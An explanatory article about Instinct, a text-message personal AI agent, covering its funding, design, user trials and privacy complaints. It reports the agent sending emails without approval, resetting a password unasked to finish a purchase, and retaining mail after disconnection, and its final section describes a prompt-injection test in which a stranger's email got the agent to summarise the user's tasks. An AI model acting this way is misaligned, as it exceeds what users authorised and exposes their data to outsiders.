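# Instinct, the text-message AI agent, and its $1 billion funding round

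## What Instinct is and where it came from

Instinct is an AI assistant that people text, call or email to plan trips, order groceries, book tables and cancel forgotten subscriptions. On 28 September 2026 its maker, the San Francisco company Spear Street Technology Inc., announced that it had raised $1 billion at a valuation of $10 billion. *Everyday personal AI assistant startup Instinct raises $1B at $10B valuation* (Dotson, 2026) names Sequoia Capital, Benchmark Capital and Coatue as the investors. *Amid Personal Assistant Investor Frenzy, Town Nears $1 Billion Valuation* (Renbarger and Newcomer, 2026) reports that the company had already raised $350 million by late August. The product was still in early access, and new users needed an invitation from an existing user or had to join a waitlist.

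### From chatbots to personal agents

A personal agent is an AI system that carries out tasks for one person using that person's accounts. It can cancel a gym membership, for example, whereas a chatbot would explain how to do it and perhaps draft a letter. Both can run on the same large language model, a program that has learned from enormous amounts of text how to continue a text sensibly. The agent also has tools, and it works in a loop. The model reads the request and the current state of the task, picks an action, checks the result and picks the next action, until the task is finished or the agent gives up.

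Instinct does much of its work through connected accounts, which are email, calendar or other accounts that the user has authorised it to read or act in. SiliconANGLE's *Consumer-focused AI assistant startup Instinct reportedly raising $250M* (2026) explains that people set Instinct up by linking it to applications such as Gmail, and it can then manage their calendar and send email for them. Large mail and calendar services offer software interfaces that let an agent fetch messages directly, without having to look at an inbox the way a person does.

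Most businesses don't offer this. A dentist's booking page, for example, is designed for a person who can see the screen and use a mouse. Computer use gets around this by having an AI model operate websites and apps through the screen, clicking and typing as a person would. Typically the model receives a picture of the screen, decides where to click, and then receives a new picture. Instinct has its own virtual phone and computer for this. The company told the press that it can "use devices the same way humans do", which Dotson takes as a sign that computer use is at the core of the product. Sacra's *Agents Without Broad Personal Data* gives Rabbit as an example of another company whose agent could log in to software and click through its screens. Sacra thinks Instinct stands out for how much personal context it asks users to share.

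One of the most common obstacles for an agent on the web is the one-time code, which a site sends by text or email to confirm a login or purchase. The code is meant to prove that the person at the keyboard also has the phone or inbox. An agent running in a data centre has neither unless the user has shared them. The agent can read a code sent to a connected email account, but if the code goes to the user's phone, it has to wait for the user to pass it along. Early testers of Instinct ran into these checks and into CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that sites use to keep software out, according to *Official Instinct Breakdown (2026)* (Zeeb, 2026). Despite the title, Zeeb wrote the piece for Vellum, a company that sells a competing assistant, which may have influenced its judgements.

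Each of these steps costs money because it requires inference, which means running a trained AI model to produce output. Inference is the main computing cost of an agent. A chatbot needs it when somebody types a question, while an agent needs it at every step of an errand, which with computer use can mean every screen. An agent that watches an inbox also needs inference for each message that arrives, even when the user isn't using the assistant.

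### OpenClaw and Poke

Other agents had already built interest in the market before Instinct arrived. SiliconANGLE counts Manus, which appeared in March 2025, as the first of the viral agents, but in the summer of 2026 people mostly compared Instinct with two later products.

OpenClaw spread in January 2026. It is free, open-source software that runs on the user's own hardware. The user writes to it through a messaging app such as Telegram, WhatsApp, Discord or Slack, and it can work around the clock as long as the machine stays on. It supports language models from more than half a dozen providers. Zeeb credits it with popularising the category and calls it the original "assistant that does things".

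The catch was getting it to run. The user has to install OpenClaw, keep it up to date, look after its security and pay a model provider for the inference. Paid hosting exists, from $49 a month, but the basic product assumes somebody who doesn't mind looking after a server. A careless setting is then the user's own problem, on a machine that may well hold the user's mail and passwords. Self-hosting does have a real attraction, which Sacra brings out: the agent can act without any one company receiving a full picture of its user's life. (If the model runs at an outside provider, that provider still receives whatever text the agent sends it.)

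Poke, from the Palo Alto startup The Interaction Company of California, requires no installation. A new user enters a phone number on a website and starts texting. Poke launched publicly in March 2026 and works over iMessage, SMS and Telegram. ChatAI's *New AI Agent 'Poke' Brings Automation to iPhone Messages and SMS* (2026), a summary of reporting by TechCrunch, lists its uses at the time: planning the day, watching for a particular email, tracking fitness goals, editing photos and controlling the lights at home. Poke began as an email-only tool. Its co-founder Marvin von Hagen told TechCrunch that users of that version "started asking Poke to remind them to take their medication", and the company expanded the product in response.

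Poke does much of this through what the company calls recipes, ready-made automations that link to services such as Gmail, Outlook, Notion, Strava and Philips Hue. Users can write their own in plain language and share them. A recipe reaches only the services it links to, so it can't reach a restaurant that takes bookings by telephone. ChatAI reports that requests could stay free if they needed no real-time inference, while the company priced heavier jobs, such as monitoring every incoming email or checking in for flights in real time, by what they cost to run. Users therefore had to pay for an assistant that noticed things unprompted, which is arguably the kind people want. Poke's owners have since sold it to Cognition, another AI company.

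In August, Heath (2026) noted in *Two new AI assistants have Silicon Valley buzzing* that early users often described Instinct as "OpenClaw for normal people". The label fits rather well. Like OpenClaw, Instinct can use a whole computer, but this one is in the cloud and Spear Street maintains it. The computer keeps its state between messages, so a task can run over several days. As with Poke, users reach the agent by texting a phone number. Heath also mentions that Instinct researches new users' backgrounds while they are still setting it up.

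It is less clear which model Instinct uses. Heath had the impression that Instinct, like Poke, coordinates off-the-shelf models, with some specialised fine-tuning (further training of an existing model for a narrower job). Zeeb describes a single proprietary model. A few days after Heath, SiliconANGLE suggested that the company might have fine-tuned an open-source model, which would make both descriptions partly right.

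### The text thread as an interface

Shinn, the founder, explained why Instinct has no app in a podcast interview released the day the funding was announced. Shinn said that Instinct is neither a new app nor a new tool, and warned against mistaking a simple interface for limited ability. Shinn's argument is that the agent has a computer, so it can do almost anything on the internet that its user could. *用户日增速10%”！成立仅1年，“当红个人AI代理”Instinct估值已达100亿美元，红杉、Benchmark等大牌VC追着投* (龙), on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, covers the interview at length.

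A text thread needs no installation and works on any phone, including an old one, and everybody already knows how to text. The assistant can also start a conversation itself, in a place where people look many times a day, whereas an app needs permission to send notifications and then has to compete with other apps' notifications. Poke's makers also chose texting, and their sign-ups grew tenfold in a couple of months, by the company's own count, which suggests that installation had been putting people off.

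The drawback of a text thread is that the user sees only what the agent writes. An agent with its own screen can display the page it is on, the half-completed form and the total before it pays, next to a button that stops it. Vellum's assistant, for instance, shows a prompt before any sensitive action, with a risk badge and a choice of Allow or Deny. An agent can ask the same question by text, but the user then has to answer without seeing what the agent sees. The investor Anish Acharya, in a comparison of three agents that Zeeb summarises, thought that Instinct had made the best choices for ordinary consumers and had hidden almost all of the machinery. The praise is deserved, but hiding the machinery also means that users cannot check what the agent is doing halfway through an errand.

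Working by text message has smaller drawbacks too. Everything happens in one continuous conversation, so messages about a flight change, a plumber and a birthday present are mixed together, and several early users asked for separate threads. An agent built on a messaging service also depends on the service's owner. Meta restricts general-purpose chatbots on WhatsApp, which limited Poke there, except in Brazil, and Meta now has a personal agent of its own.

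### Noah Shinn and Reflexion

Noah Shinn, the founder and chief executive, was 23 at the time of the round and had dropped out of college, according to *Meet Noah Shinn* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Before Instinct, Shinn worked at Sierra, a startup that makes AI agents for customer service, under Bret Taylor, a former chair of OpenAI's board. Huxiu's *23岁，10万用户，估值100亿美元* (2026) is scathing about the valuation but calls Shinn's record impressive. It describes Shinn as an early researcher at Sierra and a co-developer of τ-bench, which tests whether an AI agent can help a simulated customer while keeping to a company's rules. Instinct's work is similar to that of Sierra's agents, except that it contacts businesses on behalf of customers rather than answering customers on behalf of businesses.

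Shinn is also the first author of *Reflexion*, a widely used paper on how agents can learn from their mistakes. It first appeared in March 2023, when Shinn was 19 or 20 and at Northeastern University. Reinforcement learning, the usual way to improve a model by trial and error, adjusts the model's internal numbers over many attempts and takes a lot of computing. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) leaves those numbers unchanged. Its agent attempts a task, and an evaluator scores the attempt, sometimes with only a pass or fail. A language model then reads the record of the attempt and the score, and writes a short critique in ordinary words, explaining which step was the mistake and what to do instead. The critique goes into a memory, which the agent reads before its next try. The memory usually holds one to three critiques, because models of the time could take in only a limited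 amount of text at once.

On AlfWorld, a set of 134 text-based household tasks such as chilling a tomato, an agent with Reflexion solved 130 over repeated trials, while the same agent without it stopped improving after six or seven trials. In a typical failure, the plain agent assumed it was holding an object it had never picked up and built a long plan on that assumption. On HumanEval, a test of short programming problems, Reflexion reached 91%, against 80% for GPT-4, the previous best. Shinn and colleagues also tested whether the critique helped more than seeing the last attempt alone. On a set of reasoning questions, it added 8 percentage points. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) also uses Reflexion, again with room for three critiques.

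This method carries over only partly to errands. The researchers reset the AlfWorld environment after every failure, so a bad attempt did no lasting harm, but nobody can reset a sent email or a non-refundable ticket. The method also relies on the model's ability to judge its own work, which Shinn and colleagues concede is a weakness, and a personal agent often gets no clear signal of failure until its user complains. The paper is good evidence that Shinn was thinking hard about agents three years before Instinct reached its first users, but it does not describe how Instinct works.

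### When the company began

Accounts of the company's age differ. Huxiu dates its founding to October 2025. The Information's *Personal AI App Instinct Faces Compute Crunch*, from September 2026, calls it a "year-old startup", and 龙 also describes it as about a year old at the time of the round. In the Israeli newspaper Globes, וייזברג (2026) writes in *בלי להוציא דולר על שיווק* that it raised $1.35 billion within about a year. Sacra's company profile, *Instinct*, instead gives 2026 as the founding year. Zeeb relays a Forbes report, based on California corporate filings, that Shinn registered the legal entity in April 2026.

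The dates can all be right, since they may refer to different events. A filing records when a company registered with a state, and founders often work for months before filing. Many American startups also incorporate in Delaware and register in California only later, so a California date may not be the date of incorporation. The work must have started before April 2026, because SiliconANGLE dates the product's invite-only test to February. Shinn recalls that the product went at first to about 200 close friends and family members. April 2026 is therefore the registration date, and October 2025 is the more plausible start date for the project, although only Huxiu names that month.

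## How the agent handles email, calendars, bookings and calls

Instinct spread by invitation from Shinn's first 200 or so testers, each of whom could invite five more people, and by October it had a little over 100,000 users. Spear Street hasn't published a technical description of the product. The fullest account is Shinn's interview with Patrick O'Shaughnessy on the investing podcast *Invest Like the Best*, released on 28 September 2026. Z Finance's *对话Instinct创始人* (2026) translates the interview into Chinese, and 投中网's *硅谷最火00后，讲透了AI助理的5个非共识观点* (2026) and 虎嗅网's *一款免费的AI产品，靠什么支撑百亿美元估值？* (2026) summarize it in detail, also in Chinese. Shinn picked errands that had gone well, so the interview helps explain what the agent is supposed to do, but users' reports are a better guide to how reliably it does it.

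### Texts, calls and email

People can reach Instinct by SMS, iMessage, WhatsApp, email or phone. According to 投中网, more than half of its traffic now goes through channels other than iMessage, so the company is a little less dependent on Apple's rules.

The agent can also call the user, which is useful when they might not see a text in time. In Shinn's example, the user has five minutes left to sign a contract due at 3 p.m. Instinct calls, apologises for interrupting, says the contract is in the user's inbox and offers to send a follow-up email to bring it back to the top.

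It is unclear how many people talk to Instinct instead of typing. 虎嗅网 reports that over 90% of users mainly use their voice, whereas 投中网 reports that *some* users do over 90% of their interactions by voice. The second claim is much more plausible. Shinn apparently uses voice too, with a phone button set up to send Instinct a spoken request without unlocking the phone.

Shinn estimates that people read perhaps 80% of the first line of a message, half of the second and less of each line after that, so Instinct tries to put the main information in the first 30% of the text. The team also tests how the agent uses emoji. When a task is too big for a text message, such as planning a wedding, the agent can build a temporary web page where the user can view and change the details. This partly addresses the complaint that a text thread hides too much, but the page shows the plan, not what the agent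 is doing on its computer.

Instinct's *Privacy Policy* (2026), last revised on 26 August, covers the company's Mac and mobile phone apps. Shinn's case against apps is therefore better understood as a claim that nobody should *need* to open one to give the agent work.

In September the company announced phone concierge, a separate feature that calls businesses for restaurant reservations, doctor's appointments, cancellations and disputed bills. Software that makes such calls usually either turns the other person's speech into text, has a language model write a reply and reads it aloud, or uses a single model that handles sound directly. Spear Street hasn't disclosed which method it uses. It is also unclear whether people make some of the calls, because Dotson likens the feature to a "human-concierge" calling service that Meta is testing, and the privacy policy allows Instinct to use third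 parties to complete a task.

### Accounts, a computer and a memory

Linking a Google account gives Instinct access to Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Docs, Sheets, Slides and Tasks. Creator Economy, a newsletter that compared four personal agents, found that this took one tap on a link. For this kind of access, Google issues the agent a digital key to fetch messages and write calendar entries through Google's software interface. The user can withdraw the key without changing a password.

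That key doesn't let the agent sign in to an airline or a gym. For those, the user can give Instinct a username and password to use on its cloud computer. Zeeb reports that this computer caches credentials. A shop's website that Instinct logged in to on Monday may therefore still recognise the computer on Thursday, as it would a laptop at home.

Instinct also has its own email address, so people can write to it or forward it messages. This is separate from access to the user's mailbox, which lets it search years of old mail for a booking reference. Without that access, an agent would see only what people sent to its address.

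Neely (2026), in *Instinct invite*, called the agent's memory and recall "particularly impressive", and Shinn says it remembers where a person likes to sit on a plane and what they can't eat. Nobody outside the company knows how the memory works. A language model retains nothing from one request to the next, so agents generally save notes about the user and put the relevant ones into the next prompt. Instinct probably does something similar, and can also search the connected mailbox.

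The memory matters most for proactive work, which the agent starts without a new request. Neely receives a global news brief every morning and alerts about commute disruptions, though the alerts required access to a data service from the local transport agency. *I've been using an AI agent for a month* (Bhatia, 2026), an article for the website Android Authority, describes a morning summary of important emails. One summary covered an insurance renewal, upcoming bills and a parcel on its way.

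Shinn also wants people to hand over longer goals. A runner might ask to take half an hour off their marathon time in four months, and the agent would coordinate training, food, sleep and shopping. Instinct could plausibly send reminders for this, but it is less clear whether it could notice that the plan was failing and change it sensibly, and Shinn offered no results. The agent also has to judge when to keep quiet, since people soon tire of constant reminders.

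Two Instinct users can have their agents arrange a meeting directly with each other. The agents compare free times, choose a place and add the appointment to both calendars. What each agent may see depends on the relationship. A spouse might share nearly everything, while a colleague sees free slots and emails about a joint project. Shinn told O'Shaughnessy about six friends whose agents plan a weekly outing using their calendars, shared interests and recent Spotify listening. Once, the agents ordered a large Uber, planned a route past all six homes and warned each person a few minutes before it arrived. This coordination avoids many of the problems of the open web because one company runs all the agents, but it only works between people who have Instinct.

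The company hasn't published a full list of release dates. The table gives the date by which each feature was in place or the company had described it, so it may have been released earlier.

| Feature | In place by | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Texts, WhatsApp and phone calls with the user | 20 August 2026 | Zeeb |
| Mac and mobile apps | 26 August | Instinct |
| Email as a way to reach the agent; alerts based on location | 18 September | Neely |
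| Phone concierge | 28 September | Dotson |
| Location sharing through iMessage | 28 September | Dotson |
| Agents that coordinate with friends' agents and share files | 28 September | Dotson |
| The agent's own email address | 28 September | Z Finance |

### "I need to be in New York tonight"

Shinn's main example of a booking starts with the user saying, in one sentence, that they need to be in New York tonight. Shinn says about half of what people spend through Instinct goes to travel, so the company has good reason to get travel bookings right.

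To book a flight, the agent first checks the user's calendar, according to 虎嗅网, because the user has said when they need to arrive but not when they can leave. A four o'clock meeting, for example, would rule out an afternoon flight. The agent then looks for flights from the user's current location. It chooses the airline, cabin and seat based on the user's habits, so someone who always takes an aisle seat shouldn't have to ask for one. This account all comes from Shinn's description.

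We can only infer how Instinct searches for the flights. It could query a flight database through a software interface, which would be quick and return structured data. Or it could operate airline websites through computer use, which would work with almost any airline but take far more steps, and the agent could misread a page at any of them.

Payment is the least clear part. Shinn says that about 40% of users have given Instinct a credit card after about three weeks. To use the card at an ordinary airline checkout, Instinct would also need the traveller's name exactly as it appears on their identity document. The bank might then ask for a one-time code from the user's phone.

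It isn't clear whether Instinct asks the user before it buys something. 虎嗅网 describes a safety check, separate from the main decision-making system, that reviews an action beforehand and can block it or ask the user to confirm. An expensive same-day ticket seems like an obvious purchase to confirm, but the company hasn't published its rule for when to ask. According to Zeeb, Instinct's terms of service appoint it as the user's agent with authority to make binding transactions, so the user would probably be responsible for a non-refundable ticket it bought for the wrong day.

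The agent arranges the hotel and the car after the flight, since both depend on when the plane lands. Finally, it adds the itinerary to the calendar. This step is probably the easiest, at least for people who have linked Google, because the agent can create the entry through Google's interface without using a web page.

An early mistake can carry through to later steps. If the agent picks the wrong New York airport, it will book the car to the wrong place too, and the bookings will still look consistent with each other. Flights can also change after they are booked. Bhatia's screenshots include an automatic flight update from Instinct with a boarding pass attached, which suggests that it can keep following a trip. Bhatia's own travel requests were to watch fares and shortlist places to stay, so they tested the agent's searching but not its purchasing.

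### Cancelling a subscription

In Shinn's second example, Instinct goes through the user's bank transactions with permission, picks out the recurring charges and asks about any service the user hasn't used for months. Ordinary budgeting software can do this too. If the user agrees to cancel, Instinct logs in to the company's website. When the site asks for a one-time code, the agent gets it from the connected inbox, enters it and cancels the subscription. It then sends the user a short message with the amount saved, which in this example was $2,000 in a month.

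This is a more plausible picture of what Instinct does today than the New York trip, because Creator Economy tried something similar. The newsletter asked Instinct to look through emails for ways to save money. Instinct suggested dropping Google AI Ultra, a subscription to Google's AI services, which would save more than $1,000 a year. It also read Google's terms and found that turning off automatic renewal wouldn't end the current trial early, a useful detail that many people would have missed.

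The cancellation went less smoothly. Instinct asked for a two-factor code, a one-time code that Google requires on top of the password. When the code didn't work, Instinct asked the author to put the Google password in its vault, a store for sensitive information, and then completed the cancellation.

Instinct asked for a password even though Google had already let it read the author's mail, because permission to read mail through an interface doesn't include logging in as the user and changing a subscription. Instinct can read a login code from the inbox when a gym emails one to Gmail, but Google can hardly protect a Gmail account by sending the code to the same account, so that code normally goes to the user's phone or another device. Shinn's example leaves out accounts like this, where the user still has to help.

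A connected inbox can also get the agent past a forgotten or missing password. According to Zeeb, the investor Anish Acharya reported that Instinct once reset a password by itself to complete a purchase after a site blocked it. Zeeb doesn't give the details, but sites commonly email reset links, which an agent with access to the inbox can follow. This is resourceful but slightly alarming, because the user had presumably asked for a purchase and not a password change.

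### The models underneath

A report by 投中网 supports Heath's early impression that Instinct combines off-the-shelf models with some fine-tuning. It says the company has no foundation model of its own, meaning a large general-purpose model like those OpenAI and Google train. Instinct sends difficult planning and reasoning to the most capable models, and simpler work, such as pulling a date out of an email or sorting messages, to cheaper ones. Shinn says some cheap combinations of models came close to the best models on measures of user experience in internal tests, but the company hasn't published those tests.

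Instinct's privacy policy refers to outside AI model providers that process Google data on the company's behalf, and it reserves the right to train and fine-tune models on other user information. 虎嗅网 says the company also uses distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate the output of a larger one. Creator Economy notes that Instinct doesn't disclose which outside models it uses.

Acharya thought that a top-level agent assigns tasks to other agents. If so, the New York request would go first to a strong model that drafts the plan, and smaller models might then read the calendar or extract flight times from a page. This is a guess, but a reasonable one, because Shinn describes both the division of labour and the need to keep costs down. Shinn also describes separate safeguards against malicious incoming text and against mistaken actions by the agent.

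Instinct's quality may vary from task to task, or from week to week, as the company changes which model handles each task. A test from August may not describe the product in November, even if the text thread looks the same.

### What happened when people used it

Bhatia's month with Instinct is the most useful of the published trials, because Bhatia made ordinary requests and kept using the agent after the novelty had worn off. It watched flight prices, collected insurance quotes, and shortlisted hotels and Airbnbs for a bachelor trip. It also contacted customer support, and contacted airlines about missing loyalty points. Bhatia wrote that it handled most of the more complicated tasks surprisingly well.

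The most impressive result was an interactive wedding invitation that Bhatia wanted guests to be able to open in a browser. None of the vendors contacted could make one within the budget, but Instinct did so "without much trouble". This is a different skill from booking a hotel, and the result is easier to check because the customer can open the page and see whether it works before sending it.

The worst moment came during a much simpler job, when Instinct sent a reply to a public relations representative while Bhatia was still drafting it. No harm came of it, and Bhatia has since told the agent to always ask permission. Katie Jacobs Stanton, the founder of Moxxie Ventures, had already reported an unapproved email in August. An instruction to ask first may help, but only if the agent retains and follows it. A send button that only the user can press would be a stronger safeguard.

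Bhatia doesn't give a success rate or a full list of what went wrong. The review says that Instinct contacted the airlines about the missing points, for example, but not whether the points arrived. Reviews of personal agents often have this weakness. A reviewer can judge a chatbot's answer immediately, but an airline may take weeks to reply, and the review is published before then.

Creator Economy gave Instinct two smaller errands, booking a golf lesson and a sushi dinner. Instinct emailed the golf instructor, but the restaurant took reservations only by phone, so it scheduled a reminder to call. The trial seems to date from around the end of August, before the company announced phone concierge, so Instinct might get further with the restaurant booking now. The author would trust Instinct with personal errands such as cinema tickets but "not much beyond that".

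Other early users tried more ambitious tasks. Sheel Mohnot used Instinct to lower a Comcast bill and coordinate vendors in India over WhatsApp, according to Zeeb. Mohnot counted 677 messages and 15 completed jobs in five days, or about 45 messages per job. Some of those messages must have been casual questions or work on unfinished jobs, and the count may include both sides of the conversation. Even so, that is a lot of texting for delegated work. One early tester tried to buy tickets in heavy demand, but the attempt failed after repeated crashes.

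The best story comes from Shinn. A couple at the US Open tennis tournament appeared on the stadium's big screen and wanted the video. They gave Instinct their seat numbers, and it spent about 18 hours emailing the organisers, looking for recordings and asking customer service, until it reached the staff who edited the footage and got the clip. Booking websites don't handle requests like this. The errand also suited an agent well because failed attempts did the couple no harm. If an email went unanswered, Instinct could try somebody else.

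### Why long errands go wrong

Buying a flight leaves less room for error. Suppose an errand takes 20 steps, all of which must succeed. If the agent gets each step right 99% of the time, its chance of completing the errand without a mistake is 0.99^20, or about 82%. At 95% per step, the chance falls to 36%, so nearly two in three errands would contain a mistake.

This calculation assumes that failures are independent and that the agent never recovers from one, but real agents do recover. If the 95% agent notices and repairs half of its mistakes, it effectively gets 97.5% of steps right and finishes 60% of the errands. So it helps for an agent to check the confirmation page after a booking, or to ask about the total before it pays. Recovery also explains how the US Open search could succeed despite so many dead ends. Without recovery, an agent would need to get about 99.95% of steps right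 to finish 99% of its 20-step errands.

Shinn worked on measuring this at Sierra, before starting Instinct. In 2024 Yao, Shinn and colleagues published τ-bench, the customer-service test. A language model plays the customer of a shop or an airline, and the agent can look up orders, change bookings and issue refunds in a database. At the end, the test compares the database with the one a correct solution would have produced.

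The paper introduced a measure called pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds at the same task in *all* of k separate attempts. Programmers more often used pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. That suits code, because one can run several candidates and keep the one that works, but a flight booking needs to be right the first time.

To estimate pass^k, the researchers run a task n times and count the successes, c. The estimate for that task is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from the c successful ones. They then average the estimates over all tasks. If an agent succeeds in six of eight runs, its pass^1 is 75%, its pass^2 is 15/28, or about 54%, and its pass^4 is about 21%.

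GPT-4o, then one of the best models available, solved about 61% of the retail tasks in a single attempt, but its pass^8 was below 25%. If every task had been equally hard, a 61% success rate would have produced a pass^8 of about 2%, so the model must have been dependable on some tasks and poor on others. Similarly, somebody who learns which errands a personal agent handles reliably can get much better service than its average success rate suggests.

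Those scores are now out of date. The successor, τ²-bench, appeared in 2025 and added telephone support tasks, in which the simulated customer also has to act, for example by changing a phone's settings. In December 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 had scored 98.7% on these tasks. That would mean a pass^8 of about 90% if the failures were spread evenly over the tasks, and higher if they were concentrated in a few.

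Instinct's errands are harder than τ-bench's tasks in one respect, because τ-bench gives the agent working tools and no CAPTCHAs. Several of the failures users reported came from logins and crashing websites, which a better model can only partly fix. τ-bench can also miss failures like the unapproved emails. Under its rules, the agent must get the customer's explicit consent before changing a booking, but the score depends mainly on the final state of the database, so an agent that makes the right change without asking can still pass.

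## Privacy and security complaints, and the company's response

On 24 August 2026 TechCrunch published *Instinct's powerful AI assistant is raising privacy and security concerns*, which drew heavily on early testers' posts on X. Most of these testers liked the product. Captain Compliance's *Instinct’s AI Assistant Can Book the Table — and Keep the Inbox* reported that testers were calling it the most capable consumer agent since OpenClaw. But they worried about how Instinct used the access they had given it.

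Almost all the public evidence about these problems comes from users' own accounts. One detailed write-up comes from Captain Compliance, which sells privacy services, and two others come from companies with a competing assistant. Shorter pieces such as SC Media's *Instinct AI assistant faces privacy concerns amid praise* summarise TechCrunch, so they aren't separate confirmation. Still, the complaints are more believable because they are specific and Spear Street changed the product after at least one of them.

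### What the testers reported

Claire Vo, host of the podcast *How I AI*, disconnected Instinct from Google at 11 a.m. one day in August, but at 2 p.m. it sent Vo a summary of the inbox. When Vo asked how, the agent replied that it had kept earlier emails to search later. *«إنستينكت».. مساعد شخصي ذكي أم حصان طروادة؟* (Fouad, 2026), an article in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, gives this timeline.

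Two public databases of AI incidents describe the episode differently. The OECD's *Instinct AI Assistant Sends Unauthorized Emails and Accesses User Data* (2026) reports that Instinct kept accessing inboxes after users had revoked its access, which would mean that either Google's permission system had failed or Instinct had another way in. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1675* (2026) attributes the summary to copies that Instinct already had, and reports no confirmed access to Vo's Gmail after the disconnection. The second account is much more plausible, because Vo said that the last stored email dated from before the disconnection, and the OECD's page acknowledges that an AI system wrote its account.

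After the disconnection, Instinct could no longer fetch new mail, but Spear Street still had an archive of the old mail on its own servers, which withdrawing Google's permission did not delete. Such an archive has an ordinary engineering purpose, because searching a local copy is faster than requesting thousands of messages from Google each time. But Vo hadn't expected it to exist and at first couldn't delete it.

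The agent also told Vo that it stored the copies in plain text. This is weak evidence by itself, because a language model's statements about its maker's databases are unreliable. However, Zeeb reports that Vo found the full text of messages in a data export, which shows that the copies existed. The export doesn't show whether Spear Street encrypts them on its disks.

Peter Yang, who writes the newsletter Creator Economy, had a similar problem when Instinct refused to delete his Gmail records. The team acknowledged the gap and added a tool to the settings page for deleting external data. That is a decent response, but a product that reads people's mail should have had the tool from the start.

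Katie Jacobs Stanton called the email that Instinct sent without approval "innocuous", but she still disconnected her email account, saying that one unauthorised action can reset trust to zero. Fouad points out that disconnecting the account could prevent further emails but couldn't recall the one already sent. *The agent was told to take the keys* (Churchill, 2026) reports that an unreleased agent also sent an unrequested email in Meta's internal tests.

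Instinct took a sign-up code from Anita Kirkovska's email to finish a restaurant booking on Resy. Kirkovska objected, although most people would count the booking as a success. People tend to expect that only they will see a one-time code, but an agent with access to their inbox can read it like any other text there, and can hardly complete such bookings without doing so.

A potentially more serious case followed in September, when Instinct apparently produced a stranger's financial document. The document may have leaked from another customer's account, in which case the same flaw could expose anybody, or the model may have invented it. Invention would be an embarrassing but familiar failure, since language models can produce convincing names, balances and account numbers that belong to nobody. To tell which happened, someone would have to check whether the person and the account exist, or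 trace the text's source in the company's logs.

### The licence and the privacy policy

Testers also circulated screenshots of Instinct's terms of service, which gave Spear Street a "perpetual and irrevocable" licence to users' material, including the right to publish, distribute and modify it and to train AI models on it. Zeeb adds that the company may transfer or sub-license the licence to others.

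A service like Instinct needs some permission to copy what its users send so that it can store an email or pass a document to a restaurant, but it doesn't need a permanent right to publish their mail. Captain Compliance argues that the wording is also hard to reconcile with the deletion rights in US state privacy laws, if the company treats users' mail as training material it may keep. The licence isn't evidence that Spear Street has published anyone's mail or intends to. Companies often have lawyers draft terms as broadly as possible, and that may be all that happened here, but users would still be relying on the company not to use all the rights the terms give it.

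Two days after the TechCrunch article, Spear Street revised its privacy policy. The policy is separate from the terms of service, so the revision didn't by itself change the licence. It is hard to tell which of the policy's protections were new. Zeeb describes several of them in an article dated 20 August that also covers TechCrunch's report, so Zeeb must have updated it later.

Under the August policy, Instinct uses customers' information "to evaluate, fine-tune, and train the AI models that power our products" unless they opt out. The opt-out applies only "on a go-forward basis", so the company may keep using models it has already trained on a person's information. It covers model training but not other improvements to the service. It also doesn't apply to information flagged for safety review, which the company may still use for purposes such as training models to detect harmful content.

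Opting out doesn't undo past training, because training spreads each document's influence across a model's internal numbers, and engineers have no simple way to remove one person's emails afterward. The cleanest remedy is to retrain the model without them, which is expensive. People who don't want their emails used for training are therefore better off opting out before they connect anything.

Instinct promises more protection for Google data than for other data. The company says it doesn't train models on information "received directly from Google Workspace", which here includes Gmail, Calendar and Drive, and doesn't let outside model providers do so either. It also rules out using this data for advertising. These promises stem partly from Google's rules for apps that read user data, which Instinct's policy commits it to follow. Zeeb found no equivalent exclusion for Microsoft accounts,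 messaging apps, screen captures, audio or location.

Because of the word "directly", the exclusion depends on how Instinct gets the data. Suppose a hospital emails a test result to a Gmail user. If Instinct fetches the message through Google's interface, the exclusion applies. If the user pastes the same message into the text thread, it seems to count as something the user sent, and the company may train on it unless the user has opted out. However, the company also excludes the contents of Instinct's vault from training.

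In August, Instinct's documents were weakest on data deletion. Creator Economy's *Instinct vs Grok Bot vs ChatGPT vs Hermes* quotes a line from the privacy policy: "Disconnecting a third-party integration does not automatically delete data collected from that integration." Norton's *Is Instinct safe to use?* quotes the more explicit terms in force on 2 September as allowing the company to keep using indexed data from a disconnected service until the user asked for its deletion. Norton sells its own family assistant, but here it is quoting Instinct's terms.

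Spear Street revised the privacy policy again on 17 November. The table compares the August and September documents with the November policy as Fouad describes it.

| | August policy and September terms | November policy |
|---|---|---|
| Training on users' information | Allowed unless the user opts out | Still allowed for some information unless the user opts out |
| Training on data directly from Google Workspace | Excluded | Excluded |
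| After the user disconnects Google | The user can request deletion | The company stops using and keeping data obtained directly from Google, unless the law requires otherwise |
| After the user disconnects another service | The company may use indexed data until the user requests deletion | New data stops arriving, but old data may remain until the user requests deletion |

Disconnecting a Google account is now supposed to do roughly what Vo expected it to do in August. For everything else, users still have to both disconnect and ask for deletion. Old information can also remain in their conversations with the agent. If Instinct has summarised a bank's message in the text thread, deleting the original message won't necessarily remove the summary.

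The terms also say, as quoted by Norton, that disputes over what the agent buys for the user "are between you and the applicable Connected Service provider, not us". A traveller with a ticket for the wrong day would therefore have to argue with the airline, which can reasonably reply that it sold the ticket the agent ordered. If the traveller blames Spear Street instead, the terms rule out joining a class action and require private arbitration, which few people would go through over a $300 ticket.

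Zeeb notes that the company's privacy notice warns of unintended messages and payments, disclosure of sensitive information, and hidden instructions meant to manipulate the agent.

### How a stranger's email can give orders

Alex Cohen, a co-founder of the startup Hello Patient, tested whether Instinct would follow instructions sent by email. Cohen emailed the inbox connected to Instinct from a new Gmail account, asking the agent to summarise all of Cohen's open tasks based on the emails in that inbox. Instinct did so, and Cohen deleted the Instinct account.

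This is prompt injection, in which an agent wrongly treats text in an email or web page as an instruction from its user. It is possible because a language model receives the company's rules, the user's request and the email the agent is reading as one stream of text. Markers in the stream show who wrote each part, but the model is only trained to follow them, and sufficiently persuasive text can sometimes override that training.

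A well-written database program sends commands and data separately, so if a customer types a command into the name field, the program just stores it as a name. Nobody has found an equally firm way to separate the two inside a language model, which is why TWiT's *Tokens in the Stream* (2026), an episode of the podcast *Security Now*, calls prompt injection an unsolved and possibly unsolvable problem.

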